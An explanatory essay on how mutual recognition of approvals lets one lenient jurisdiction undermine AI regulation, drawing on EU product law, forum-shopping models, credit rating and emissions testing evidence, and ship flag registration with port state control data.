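# How a single permissive jurisdiction weakens AI rules that rely on mutual recognition

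## What does it mean to recognise another jurisdiction's approval?

Mutual recognition means that jurisdictions accept one another's registrations, certificates or approvals without repeating the check. A firm that wants to sell a machine in ten countries can then get one approval instead of ten. The home jurisdiction registers, certifies or approves the product or its maker. The host jurisdiction is where people use the product, and its authorities accept that decision. Governments have made such arrangements for machinery, medical devices, ships and professional licences, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 relies on them for some AI systems.

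A host that accepts a foreign approval saves itself the work of checking, but its people's safety then depends on how good the foreign check was. How much authority the host hands over depends on whether it has agreed to accept the home jurisdiction's rules, only its checks, or a legal status that the home jurisdiction has granted, such as a ship's nationality.

An invented product, a hand guard for factories, illustrates the differences. It uses a camera and a program to stop an industrial press when a worker's hand comes too close. A small firm in Portugal makes it, and the firm's first foreign customer is a factory in Spain.

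### Doing without recognition

Under national treatment, a basic principle of world trade law, Spain applies its own requirements to every hand guard on its territory and must treat Portuguese ones no worse than Spanish ones. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, a study for the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), point out that this rules out plain discrimination but does little about barriers caused by differences between countries' rules and tests. The Portuguese firm could sell under ten fair regimes and still have to pay for ten tests. But Spain keeps full control over its own requirements, so another country's approval of a bad hand guard has no effect on Spanish factories.

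At the other extreme, a single central authority decides for all the participating states, as a common agency does for food safety in Australia and New Zealand. A firm applies once and has no easier country to apply to. But each state gives up its separate say, a large concession that most governments have made only in a few fields.

Mutual recognition lies between the two. Each state keeps its own authorities, and their decisions take effect abroad.

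### Recognising rules

The classic case is *Cassis de Dijon* (1979). Rewe, a German retail group, wanted to import the blackcurrant liqueur from France, where shops sold it freely at 15 to 20% alcohol. The German state spirits monopoly refused permission because German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25%. The European Court of Justice held that Germany could not keep the drink out. If producers lawfully make and market a drink in one member state, the others must in principle admit it, even if it breaks their own rules on what such a drink should be.

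The judges left some exceptions. A host country may still enforce a rule that it needs for effective tax supervision, public health, fair trading or consumer protection. Germany argued on public health grounds that weak drinks build up a tolerance to alcohol more easily than strong ones, but this did not persuade the court, because German shops already sold many weak drinks. Germany also argued that makers of weak liqueurs had an unfair advantage, because heavy taxes made alcohol by far the most expensive ingredient.

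Germany's remaining argument looks stronger in hindsight. Its government said that if every drink could be sold across the member states once it met the rules of the country of production, the lowest alcohol content that any state permitted would become the common standard. It added that the requirement might end up having no effect, because several states had no minimum. The Court did not dispute this prediction, but answered that a label giving the origin and alcohol content would protect buyers well enough.

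That seems a fair answer for liqueur, since anyone can read "17%" on a bottle, but a buyer can't tell from the casing of a hand guard whether it misses one hand in a thousand. The case for recognising another country's rules is strongest where mistakes do little harm and buyers can see what they are getting, and safety products mostly meet neither condition.

Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two working examples of governments recognising each other's rules for goods: the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, which allows goods that can lawfully be sold in one country to be sold in the other. None of the 99 regional trade agreements they examined required or promoted mutual recognition of technical regulations or standards. Both examples rest on unusually close political ties, and in both, the governments use common rules instead where the risks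 are higher.

### Recognising checks

The *Cassis* judgment obliged states to accept one another's goods without giving them any reason to trust goods they had not examined. The European Commission's *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) traces the EU's policy on conformity assessment to that gap. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product, system or organisation meets set requirements; for products it usually means testing, inspection and certification before sale. From 1985 the EU wrote common "essential requirements" for whole classes of product, such as toys and machinery, and let an assessor in any member state check a product against them. Spain and Portugal then have the same rules for hand guards, and Spain accepts somebody else's finding that a particular hand guard meets them.

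Countries with different rules can also share checks. In a traditional mutual recognition agreement on conformity assessment, an assessor in the exporting country tests the product against the importing country's requirements. Under Article 1 of the agreement between Britain and Switzerland (UK Government, 2022), each side accepts reports and certificates "certifying conformity to the requirements of the other Party". A Swiss laboratory working under the agreement therefore has to know British law. The importing country keeps its own rules and trusts the foreign laboratory only to apply them properly. In a 2023 survey notice, the European Commission listed agreements of this broad type with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States.

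### Recognising a status

With ships' flags, by contrast, each state decides which ships to register. Registration gives a ship that state's nationality, which other states accept as a fact. On the high seas, the ship is in principle subject to that state's authority alone.

A certificate that a hand guard meets the requirements can be wrong, and a second laboratory can check it by testing the guard. A ship's nationality cannot be checked this way, because registration determines it. If Liberia has registered a ship, the ship is Liberian, however carelessly the registrar looked at it. A port that distrusts the register can inspect the ship when it arrives, but the inspection cannot show that the ship has a different nationality.

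### From accreditation to the factory floor

Most AI rules that depend on recognition rely on recognising another jurisdiction's checks, which involves a longer chain of people than other forms of recognition. *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) notes that the Act borrows the conformity assessment procedure from EU product law and applies it only to high-risk systems.

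For simple, low-risk products, EU law often lets the maker do all the checking and declare the result. Suppose, though, that hand guards need an outside assessor. The Portuguese firm may pick any notified body in the EU that covers such products, and it picks one in Austria. A notified body is an organisation, usually private, that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments valid across the EU.

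The Austrian assessor had to be checked before it could issue certificates. This is usually done through accreditation, which officially confirms that an assessor is competent and independent. Accreditation always covers a defined range of work, so competence in lifts does not count for cameras. Each member state may have only one national accreditation body, and accreditation bodies from other states evaluate it at least every four years. The accredited assessor then applies to the notifying authority, the public body that designates assessors and reports them to the Commission and the other member states. Under the newer product laws, those states have two weeks to object, or two months if the authority chose not to rely on accreditation. If no state objects, the assessor can issue certificates that count in Spain, and Austria is responsible to the other states for the assessor's competence.

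The assessor examines a specimen of the hand guard and its technical file, runs tests, and issues a type-examination certificate. Depending on the law for that product, either the maker or a notified body then checks that production units match the specimen. The maker signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE marking on the casing, and remains responsible for the whole product. Spain must then presume that the hand guard complies. Its authorities may not demand another approval, but they can still test units on sale (market surveillance) and act against a hand guard that breaks the rules or turns out to be dangerous.

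In this chain, the maker pays the notified body, which pays the accreditation body. The Spanish factory and the Spanish authorities are not party to either payment, although the certificate is meant to protect them. An EU regulation of 2008, which the European Commission explains in its guide, forbids accreditation bodies to compete with one another or make a profit for their owners, and an assessor must generally use the accreditation body of its own country. Notified bodies, however, compete for business from the firms whose products they assess. The Commission's guidance asks them to see themselves as providing a service to industry and also to stay free of commercial pressure, but a business may not always be able to do both.

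Correia de Brito and colleagues argued that competition between assessors would not cause a race to the bottom, because all assessors must meet the same high standard to be accredited. This assumes that accreditation bodies and notifying authorities are equally strict everywhere and notice if an assessor's standards later slip. The record of medical device certification gives some reason to doubt this.

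### Why states accept it

The most obvious benefit of recognition is that nobody pays for the same test twice. Even where two countries' requirements differ and a product needs two assessments, one laboratory can do both more cheaply than two laboratories could. Products also reach the market sooner, and makers no longer risk failing a foreign laboratory's slightly different test after passing the domestic one. Regulators may learn from one another while they negotiate, and may also save staff time, although Correia de Brito and colleagues found no data on that.

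Measured effects on trade are positive but modest. The same study cites an estimate that trade rises by about 7% when a regional agreement tackles technical barriers. Mutual recognition agreements cluster in telecoms equipment and electronics, where parts cross many borders and delay is expensive.

Recognising another jurisdiction's checks removes only a small part of the cost, however. Estimates from 2013 put the cost of all non-tariff barriers, which for goods are mostly regulatory, at 21.5% for American goods entering the EU and 25.4% for European goods entering the United States. Duplicate testing accounts for no more than a few percentage points of that, by the OECD study's rough estimate. Most of the rest comes from differences between the rules themselves, and a host can avoid that cost only by adopting common rules or accepting foreign ones. Larger savings therefore require forms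 of recognition that are more demanding for the host.

Even the modest form of recognition needs a good deal of trust. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's checks in six sectors, with support from business and top political leaders. By 2016 the agreement was working in only two of the six, which made up about a fifth of the trade that negotiators had expected it to cover.

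### Lenient states and weak assessors

Suppose now that the hand guard fails to detect dark gloves in poor light, and a worker in Spain loses a finger. The certificate was in order and the maker followed every step. A check failed somewhere before the product reached Spain, and it matters a great deal who was responsible for it.

The fault may lie with one weak assessor in a strict state. Austria has competent officials and a demanding accreditation body, and every other Austrian laboratory would have rejected the hand guard, but this one tested it only in bright light because its engineers were short of time. A maker who wanted an easy certificate would have to find that particular firm. Once the authorities learn of the problem, the law obliges them to suspend or withdraw the firm's designation.

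The fault may instead lie with the state. A lenient jurisdiction is a home jurisdiction that passes products most others would refuse, whether because of weak rules, weak checks or lack of capacity. Where states share the same rules, as EU members do for hand guards, a state can hardly be lenient through its rules, but it can still be lenient through supervision. For example, its notifying authority might have two overworked employees and not have visited a laboratory in years. A maker then only needs to find such a country, and officials there are unlikely to fix the problem, so correction has to come from outside. The European Commission can ask the state for evidence that its assessor is competent, raise the matter with the other member states, or begin infringement proceedings. All of these are slower than a national authority striking a laboratory off its own list.

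What the host recognises determines whether it is exposed to lenient states, lenient assessors or both. If it accepts foreign rules, no assessor need be involved, and Germany's complaint about liqueur was only about lenient states. The decision to give a ship its flag also belongs to the state, even if it hires others to do the work. If the host recognises foreign checks, either the state or the assessor can be too lenient, and someone in a Spanish factory could not tell which was at fault.

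An assessor can also choose its country. A laboratory that expects trouble from a strict authority might set up an office in a more lenient country, seek designation there, and keep working where it always has. Under the Commission's guidance, which is meant to prevent this, an assessor must be a legal entity in the state that designates it. Authorities should not accept a head office with a handful of sales staff while the testing happens elsewhere, but it is the authority in the more lenient country that has to apply this test.

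## How can one lenient jurisdiction weaken the rules of all the others?

Under mutual recognition, a product approved in one jurisdiction can be sold in all the others, while a refusal often has no effect beyond the authority that issued it. One lenient authority can therefore let a bad product into every market, not only its own, even if the other twenty-six authorities in a group of twenty-seven have refused it.

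The lenient jurisdiction may have little reason to change. It collects fees, and perhaps gains some jobs and prestige, from every applicant it attracts, but if its people make up 2% of the market, they suffer only about 2% of the harm. *Forum Selling* (Reilly and Klerman, 2016) describes a similar incentive among judges. Some judges want more cases for prestige, local benefits or re-election. When plaintiffs can choose the court, these judges have a reason to make the law more favourable to them. Applicants also benefit when an authority is lenient only because it lacks staff.

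### Applicants go to the lenient authority

Suppose that 27 authorities approve AI systems for a common market. Twenty-six of them wrongly approve 2% of unsafe systems, and the last approves 40%. These numbers are invented, but they make it easy to compare the sizes of the different effects.

If makers chose an authority at random, 3.4% of unsafe systems would get through (26 × 2% plus 40%, divided by 27). But makers can also go forum shopping, which means choosing an authority because they expect it to be easier. If the makers of unsafe systems all go to the lenient authority, 40% of their systems pass, about twelve times the random rate, even though no authority has changed its standards.

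Makers of unsafe systems may choose a lenient assessor without knowing that their systems are unsafe. A firm with thin documentation or a tight launch date has ordinary commercial reasons to prefer an easy assessor, and some of these firms will have dangerous products. Switching assessors is also cheap, since a firm may only have to send its file to a different address, whereas a firm that wants laxer pollution rules may have to move a factory.

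### Refused applicants try again

Repeat application means applying to another assessor after each refusal until one approves. If the makers of unsafe systems try all 27 authorities, and each authority's mistakes are independent of the others', about 65% of the systems eventually pass. The other 35% or so are refused everywhere, since 26 authorities each refuse an unsafe system 98% of the time and the lenient one refuses it 60% of the time (0.98^26 × 0.6 ≈ 0.35).

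Repeat applications can also get unsafe systems through. If all 27 authorities were strict and each approved 2% of unsafe systems, about 42% would still get through if firms applied to every authority. In practice few firms would make 27 applications, since each one costs money and takes months. An unsafe system has a 10% chance of approval after five attempts at strict authorities and an 18% chance after ten. A lenient authority gives it a 40% chance on the first attempt, so leniency matters most to applicants who lack the money or time to keep trying.

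Refused applicants do sometimes go elsewhere. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they sold. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, cite testimony by Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager at Moody's. Kolchinsky refused only one questionable deal while running a rating team, and the banker hired another agency and still got the two top ratings he wanted.

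Buyers seldom hear about such refusals. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) explains that certifiers tend to keep them quiet because sellers pick the certifier and don't want a refusal on record. In the paper's model, sellers often start with a demanding certifier and try a less demanding one if refused. Buyers come to suspect that any product with a second-rate certificate has failed elsewhere. This gives sellers another reason to try a demanding certifier first, which makes the suspicion more accurate. The model is more reassuring than the 27 authorities in one respect, because even its least demanding certifier always catches the very worst products, while a lenient jurisdiction may not.

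### When authorities make the same mistakes

The 65% figure assumes that the outcome of each new application is independent of the others. In practice, authorities often read the same file, apply the same technical standard and use the same test methods, so a flaw that the standard doesn't cover will get past most of them. This correlation between their errors changes the figures considerably.

Suppose that one unsafe system in ten has a flaw that is hard to find. Each strict authority misses such a flaw 20% of the time and catches everything else, so it still passes 2% of unsafe systems overall. The lenient authority misses all the hard flaws and a third of the others, so it again passes 40%. In the extreme case, all the strict authorities pass exactly the same 2% of unsafe systems, and the lenient one passes those and many more. The table gives the percentage of unsafe systems that get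 approval in each case.

| How approval works | Independent errors | Some flaws hard for everyone | Strict authorities all miss the same systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One authority, chosen at random | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Straight to the lenient authority | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| All 27 in turn until one says yes | 65% | 40% | 40% |
| All 27 in turn, with no lenient member | 42% | 10% | 2% |
| Lenient authority and one strict authority must both agree | 0.8% | 2% | 2% |

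When strict authorities tend to make the same errors, repeat applications among them are much less dangerous, because a system that one has caught will probably be caught by the next. The lenient authority still passes 40%, so once errors overlap heavily, it accounts for nearly all the damage.

Correlated errors also make a second opinion less valuable. If the lenient authority and one strict authority must both approve a system, 0.8% of unsafe systems pass when their errors are independent (40% of 2%), but 2% pass when the lenient authority also makes every mistake the strict one makes. The pass rate can't exceed the strict authority's own error rate, provided that authority does its own checking and the applicant gets only one try. If the applicant can try all 26 strict authorities for the second approval, the 0.8% rises to about 16%, again assuming independent errors. This is one reason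 to assign assessors at random instead of letting applicants choose them.

Applicants also learn from refusals. A firm that is told why its product failed may fix the fault, or it may change the product just enough to pass the test it failed. If it does the latter, its chance of approval rises with each attempt, and the table is too optimistic.

### Strict authorities loosen to keep business

So far the strict authorities have kept their standards while applicants went elsewhere. Authorities that depend on fees, or whose governments want the industry to stay, may soon lower their standards. If the 26 strict authorities let their error rate slip from 2% to 4%, the share of unsafe systems that pass rises from 3.4% to 5.3%, even if makers choose an authority at random.

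The best evidence comes from private inspectors. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 stations in New York State. The price of a test was fixed, so stations could not attract customers by charging less, but they could do so by passing their cars. Each additional station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, this meant passing about one in 100 cars that should have failed.

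The effect per rival is small, and denser areas might differ in other ways, but two further results make competition the likely explanation. Stations that tested only their own organisation's fleet, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when rivals were nearby. Competition also had little effect on cars from model year 2001 onwards, for which the testing rules left mechanics less room to cheat. New stations, which had to find customers quickly, reacted more strongly to rivals than established ones did.

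Credit rating agencies have relaxed their ratings when a competitor was more lenient. Griffin and colleagues studied collateralised debt obligations, which are pools of loans cut into slices of different risk. Moody's and S&P often rated the same pool using different models. When Moody's model allowed 10% more of a pool to be rated AAA, the top grade, than S&P's did, S&P typically rated about 7% more of it AAA than its own model supported. When S&P's assumptions were more generous, Moody's went beyond its own model by about 3.5%. These adjustments predicted later downgrades, so they probably did not reflect better information about the loans.

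In the same data, investors paid more for AAA slices that both agencies had rated, but those slices defaulted more often than slices that only one had rated. A second assessor gives much less protection when the two watch each other and both want the client's next deal than when they work independently.

Shopping by applicants and loosening by assessors can also respond differently to reform. Since 2013, EU law has required more disclosure and at least two ratings for each structured finance product. In *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025) studied 12,469 European slices of these products issued between 1998 and 2018. After the reforms, investors no longer treated identical ratings as a sign that agencies had loosened their standards to please the issuer, but signs of shopping remained, especially among slices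 with few published ratings. The study could not separate the effect of the law from that of the financial crisis.

Inspection stations and rating agencies are private firms that depend on their customers for revenue. A tax-funded public authority has less to lose when an applicant leaves, although many authorities charge fees and some governments care about hosting an industry. Aka (2012) models drug agencies under mutual recognition and notes that they could compete on the accuracy of their reviews as well as on fees, and that either kind of competition might lower standards.

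### What happens when buyers can tell certificates apart

This need not do much harm if buyers know which certificates are easy to get. Lerner and Tirole (2006) model this idea in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. The owner of a product chooses a certifier, which studies the product and may ask for changes before deciding whether to endorse it. Buyers then decide whether to adopt the product. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse it, but buyers trust its endorsement more, so the owner has to weigh the chance of endorsement against buyers' trust.

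Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, restate the model formally. A buyer's benefit is *a* + *b* + *c*. Everyone can see *a*, the product's general attractiveness, but only the certifier discovers *b*, its hidden quality. The owner can add *c*, a concession such as a free licence. The certifier endorses the product if *a* + *b* + *c* + *απ* is at least zero, where *π* is the owner's profit and *α* is the weight the certifier gives it. A certifier with *α* = 0 endorses exactly what buyers would want, and a higher *α* lowers the standard a product must meet.

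This example leaves out concessions and assumes that hidden quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and +10. Buyers would want a product with an attractiveness of −2 only if its hidden quality were above +2, which happens 40% of the time. A friendly certifier might endorse it whenever its hidden quality is above −6, which happens 80% of the time. The average hidden quality of what it endorses is then +2, just enough to cancel the −2, so buyers still follow the endorsement. If the bar were any lower, they would ignore it. A product with an attractiveness of −6 needs a certifier whose bar is at least +2, so it is endorsed at most 40% of the time.

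The weaker the product, the tougher the certifier its owner has to choose, which is the opposite of what people usually fear from forum shopping. Lerner and Tirole conclude that regulation can't improve on private choices when a product is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation lowers welfare when the product is attractive. The evidence broadly fits their model. Chiao and colleagues compared nearly 60 bodies that set technical standards in electronics, telecoms and computing, and found that the bodies friendlier to technology owners asked owners for fewer concessions and tended to work in more mature fields. However, maturity is only a rough measure of attractiveness, and the sample left out bodies that had already failed.

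The result depends on buyers being free to refuse. If the law requires hosts to treat all certificates alike, the owner no longer has to persuade anyone and wants only the best chance of being certified. Every owner then prefers the certifier with the lowest standard, and owners of weak products gain most from the change. This goes beyond the published model, but it follows directly once buyers can no longer refuse.

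Suppose that 1,000 systems apply to the 27 authorities, and that 900 of them are safe and pass everywhere. The makers of safe systems spread themselves evenly, so about 33 use the lenient authority. The makers of the 100 unsafe systems all go there, and 40 get through. Of that authority's 73 certificates, 40 (55%) are then for unsafe systems, while the other 867 certificates in the market are all for safe ones. If buyers knew this, they would refuse the lenient authority's certificates, makers of safe systems would go elsewhere to avoid the association, and its certificates would soon be worthless. But if the law treats every certificate alike and buyers can't see who issued which, they can't avoid the 4% or so of all 940 certificates that are for unsafe systems, and makers of safe systems have no reason to leave the lenient authority.

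Private buyers may still be able to reject products that public authorities must accept. A factory, for example, can insist on a certificate from a laboratory it trusts. But pedestrians can't choose the software in passing cars, and job applicants can't choose the program that sorts their applications.

Credit ratings show what can happen when the law rewards a label itself. *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Harris, Opp and Opp, 2010) notes that banks had to hold five times as much in reserve against securities rated BBB+ as against those rated AAA. An AAA label was therefore worth money to a bank even if the bank doubted it. In the paper's model, once that benefit passes a certain threshold, the rating agency stops gathering information and hands out high grades. Below the threshold, the benefit can either increase or reduce the information the agency gathers. The paper connects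 this to the AAA ratings given to about 60% of collateralised debt obligations, against 1% of corporate bonds. That comparison is weak evidence, because banks designed these products to have a large, safe top slice. The more worrying implication is that a legal duty to honour a label can reduce the effort that goes into awarding it.

### The case for letting jurisdictions compete

The argument above depends on the strict authorities being right, and they may not be. Officials get blamed for approving dangerous products but rarely for keeping out useful ones, so they have a constant incentive to be too strict or too slow.

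Suppose that strict authorities also refuse 20% of safe systems, while the lenient one refuses only 5%. Of the same 1,000 systems, the strict authorities approve 720 safe ones and 2 unsafe ones, while the lenient authority approves 855 safe ones and 40 unsafe ones. The lenient authority therefore approves 135 more safe systems and 38 more unsafe ones. That trade is bad if an unsafe system does more than about three and a half times as much harm as a safe one does good, and reasonable otherwise. The ratio of harm to good is probably far higher for medical software or self-driving cars, but it won't be for many other products.

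In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout gave the classic argument for competition between jurisdictions. Towns offer different mixtures of taxes and services, residents move to the mixture they like, and a town that taxes too much for the services it provides loses people. The American law professor Roberta Romano applied similar reasoning to company law. An American firm can incorporate in any state, and critics had long complained that Delaware attracted firms by favouring managers over shareholders. Romano replied that investors would pay less for shares in a company governed by bad law, so managers who need capital have reason to choose a state whose law investors like. On this view, Delaware's popularity is evidence that its law is good for investors.

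Some people extend the argument to recognition between countries. The Mercatus Center's *Talking the Talk, or Walking the Walk?*, a paper from an American free-market research centre, proposes that regulators recognise foreign investor-protection systems based on their measured results. It argues that this would produce healthy competition without a race to the bottom, in which jurisdictions keep lowering their standards to avoid losing business to one another.

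Competition can also push standards up. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's strict limits on car emissions. California is too large a market for car makers to give up, and building one clean model is often cheaper than building two. Once a firm has paid to meet the strict standard, it has reason to want the same standard elsewhere, so that its competitors have to pay too. The essay collection *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* states that virtually all scholars who have studied the matter dispute a general race to the bottom.

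It is less clear how far the California effect reaches. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, used data on what American states spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994, and found at best a minor role for California. Because they looked at pollution spending in general, the result does not contradict the story about cars, but it suggests that cars may be a special case.

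### What decides the direction

Much of the evidence against a race to the bottom concerns where firms put their factories. Faure (2023) notes that environmental rules make up only a small part of the cost of an investment, so a state that relaxes them may attract no firms. That reasoning applies less well to certificates, because an applicant can change authority while keeping its factory, workers and customers, and approval may determine whether it can sell in the market at all. Even a modest difference in strictness could therefore lead applicants to switch.

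The California effect works because California can keep non-compliant cars out. A jurisdiction that recognizes foreign approvals gives up some of that power. Even if it accepts only foreign checks and keeps its own standard, and makers everywhere still design for that standard, a maker who falls short can look for an assessor who won't notice. Large markets can therefore raise the written requirements in a recognition system without raising the quality of the checking.

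Competition between jurisdictions is likely to improve rules, or at least correct overly strict ones, when the people who choose the jurisdiction also bear the consequences, as investors do in Romano's account, or when buyers can see who approved a product and refuse it. It also helps if a large host keeps control of its own border and the test leaves little room for discretion. Verdier (2011), writing about financial regulation, finds that recognition between two countries works best when they have similar aims and resources, sign agreements on joint enforcement, and limit how long recognition lasts so that they have to renegotiate. Recognition is less likely to work when one side hopes to use it to raise the other's standards.

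Competition between jurisdictions lowers standards when the harm falls on people outside the lenient jurisdiction, who had no part in choosing it, and when other jurisdictions must accept every approval regardless of where it was granted. The problem gets worse when applicants can easily switch jurisdictions, when refusals are kept secret, and when assessors depend on applicants' fees for their income. Ship registration meets several of these conditions, and records of detained and lost ships can be used to compare the countries where ships are registered.

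*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage, where firms exploit gaps between countries' rules, and fragmentation, where each country insists on its own rules. Countries with similar interests are likely to respond by forming clubs, though rivalry over the technology may push governments towards isolation instead. A club whose members recognise one another's approvals would still be exposed to its most lenient member, because firms could seek approval there and use it in the other countries.

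## What happened when ships could choose their flag?

Shipowners have been able to choose between strict and lenient jurisdictions for most of a century, and port inspectors publish records of how each flag's ships perform. As the theory of regulatory competition predicts, many owners moved to registries with lower taxes and lighter rules. Yet the largest of those registries now have inspection records close to those of some traditional maritime states. The worst ships mostly fly the flags of small registries, or flags they have no right to fly, and many of them avoid ports where foreign inspectors could board them.

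### How a ship gets its nationality

To register a ship, its owner must show a state's registry who owns the ship, which ship it is, and that any previous registry has removed it. If the registry accepts the application, it issues a certificate and the ship may fly that state's flag. That state is then the ship's flag state, which is the home jurisdiction in this case. Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) lets each state set its own conditions for registration. Some states accept only ships that their own citizens or companies own. An open registry also accepts foreign owners, and its critics call its flag a "flag of convenience".

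Article 94 of the convention lists the duties a flag state takes on in return. The state must survey a ship before registering it and at suitable intervals afterwards, make sure the crew is qualified, and hold an inquiry after a serious accident on the high seas. It must also follow the generally accepted international rules, most of which come from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Nearly all flag states have joined the main safety conventions, so lenient and strict registries differ less in their safety rules than in how seriously they apply them. Taxes, fees and rules about whom an owner may hire still vary a great deal.

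A small state with thousands of foreign-owned ships around the world can't survey them all with its own staff. It usually authorises classification societies to survey ships and issue safety certificates in its name. These societies are non-governmental bodies that inspect ships against technical rules. Under IMO's *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* (2026), states should set clear procedures for choosing the societies and monitor their work, and may contract a private company to run the registry itself. The shipowner normally chooses one of the authorised societies and pays it, so an owner who wants lenient inspections can look for both a lenient flag state and a lenient society.

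### Open registries and the "genuine link"

Panama, Liberia and Honduras attracted many foreign shipowners after the Second World War, according to *From 'Flags of Convenience' to 'Flags of Deceit'* (Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, 2025). Trade unions objected that such states could not control safety or working conditions on board. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), which represents seafarers' unions, still makes that case. Its *Flag State Performance* argues that owners who choose more reputable flags can be at a competitive disadvantage, and that hidden ownership makes high standards impossible to guarantee.

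Open registries kept growing all the same. At the start of 2026, Liberia's ships could carry 447 million tons, Panama's 350 million and the Marshall Islands' 318 million, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026), a data page of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Together they had more than two fifths of the world's capacity of 2.5 billion tons. The largest shipowning countries are Greece, China and Japan. A year earlier, 70% of the world's tonnage, and 88% of Greek-owned tonnage, flew a flag other than that of the owner's country, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025). Not every foreign flag belongs to an open registry, but the ten largest open registries alone hold 55% of world tonnage, according to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* by ISL, a German shipping research institute.

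In the 1950s the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, tried to limit this practice. Its draft said that other states had to recognise a ship's nationality only if there was a "genuine link" between the ship and its flag state. A common proposal for defining the link was that residents of the flag state should own most of the ship, but national practice varied so much that the Commission left the question open. Article 91 of the convention still says that "there must exist a genuine link", without defining the term. In 1986 governments negotiated a separate UN convention on ship registration, with rules on ownership and crewing, but too few have ratified it for it to take effect.

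A 1999 case about a ship called the *Saiga* showed how little the "genuine link" requirement could do. Guinea argued that it need not recognise the ship's nationality because the flag state, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, had no authority over the owner or operator and so could not control the ship. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea disagreed, holding that the requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties, not to give other states a ground for challenging a registration. A state that suspects poor control may report the facts to the flag state, which must then investigate, but this remedy is close to useless if the flag state is itself at fault.

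There is a good case for the ruling. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho points out that the opposite decision would have put most of the world's merchant fleet in doubt. Ownership is also a poor guide to how well a flag state controls its ships. In the 1960s people thought that a flag state needed consulates, ports and a navy, but a responsible registry can now manage with a few offices in major shipping centres, reputable classification societies and a willingness to remove bad ships. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which use private companies to run their registries, have good reputations on that basis. But the ruling left host jurisdictions without a right to reject a lenient flag, so they had to find another way to protect themselves.

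### Inspecting foreign ships in port

Ships have to enter ports in other states' territory to make money. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker under the Liberian flag, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, fourteen European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (the Paris MoU), agreeing to share the work of inspecting foreign ships. It now has 27 active members, including Canada, and suspended Russia in May 2022. Similar agreements cover most other regions.

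Under a principle called "no more favourable treatment", the members apply the international safety conventions to every ship that calls at their ports, even if its flag state never joined those conventions. An owner therefore gains nothing in port by choosing the flag of a state outside them.

Inspectors can't board every ship, so a shared database rates each ship's risk by its type, its age, its past inspections, and the records of its flag, classification society and operating company. A high-risk ship is due for another inspection after five or six months, while a low-risk ship can go two or three years. An officer checks the ship's certificates and general condition, and inspects it in more detail if something seems wrong. The officer lists minor faults for the crew to fix, but detains a ship with a dangerous fault until the owner has dealt with it.

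According to Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, found at least one fault in 9,879 of them and detained ships in 688 (4.18%). They also banned ships from all their ports 19 times, up from 15 in 2024. Most bans follow repeated detentions, and most of the rest follow an owner's failure to take a ship to a repair yard as promised.

Each detention also counts against the flag. The Paris MoU ranks every flag with at least 30 inspections over three years by comparing its detentions with a yardstick of 7%. For a flag with *N* inspections, it calculates two limits:

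0.07*N* ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.07 × 0.93))

The last part allows for chance, since a flag with few inspections might have a high detention rate just through bad luck. Flags with fewer detentions than the lower limit go on the white list, those above the upper limit go on the black list, and the others go on the grey list. Panama had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025, which gives limits of 369 and 433. Inspectors detained its ships 338 times, so Panama is on the white list.

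The lists affect owners because only ships from white-listed flags can qualify as low-risk, and the flag state must also show that it has been through an IMO audit. If a registry accepts bad ships, its good customers therefore face extra inspections, and they can move to another flag. Hosts cannot refuse to recognize a ship's nationality, but they can use these inspections to make a lenient flag less attractive to owners.

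### How the flags compare

The latest lists have 40 white flags, 19 grey and 10 black. The five largest open registries, Liberia, Panama, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas, are all white. But the 7% yardstick is generous, because inspectors detained ships in only about 4% of inspections over the three years. The last column of the table applies the same formula with a 4% yardstick.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | Official list | List with a 4% yardstick |
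|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White | White |
| Bahamas | 1,604 | 40 | 2.5% | White | White |
| United Kingdom | 696 | 19 | 2.7% | White | Grey |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White | Grey |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black | Black |
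| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black | Black |

Malta, the Bahamas and the Marshall Islands do well on either measure. Britain falls to the grey list under the stricter one, partly because it has fewer inspections, so chance affects its result more. Liberia is close to average and Panama is clearly worse, though Panama is still much closer to Norway than to Cameroon. The ten black-listed flags accounted for about 5% of inspections and a fifth of detentions.

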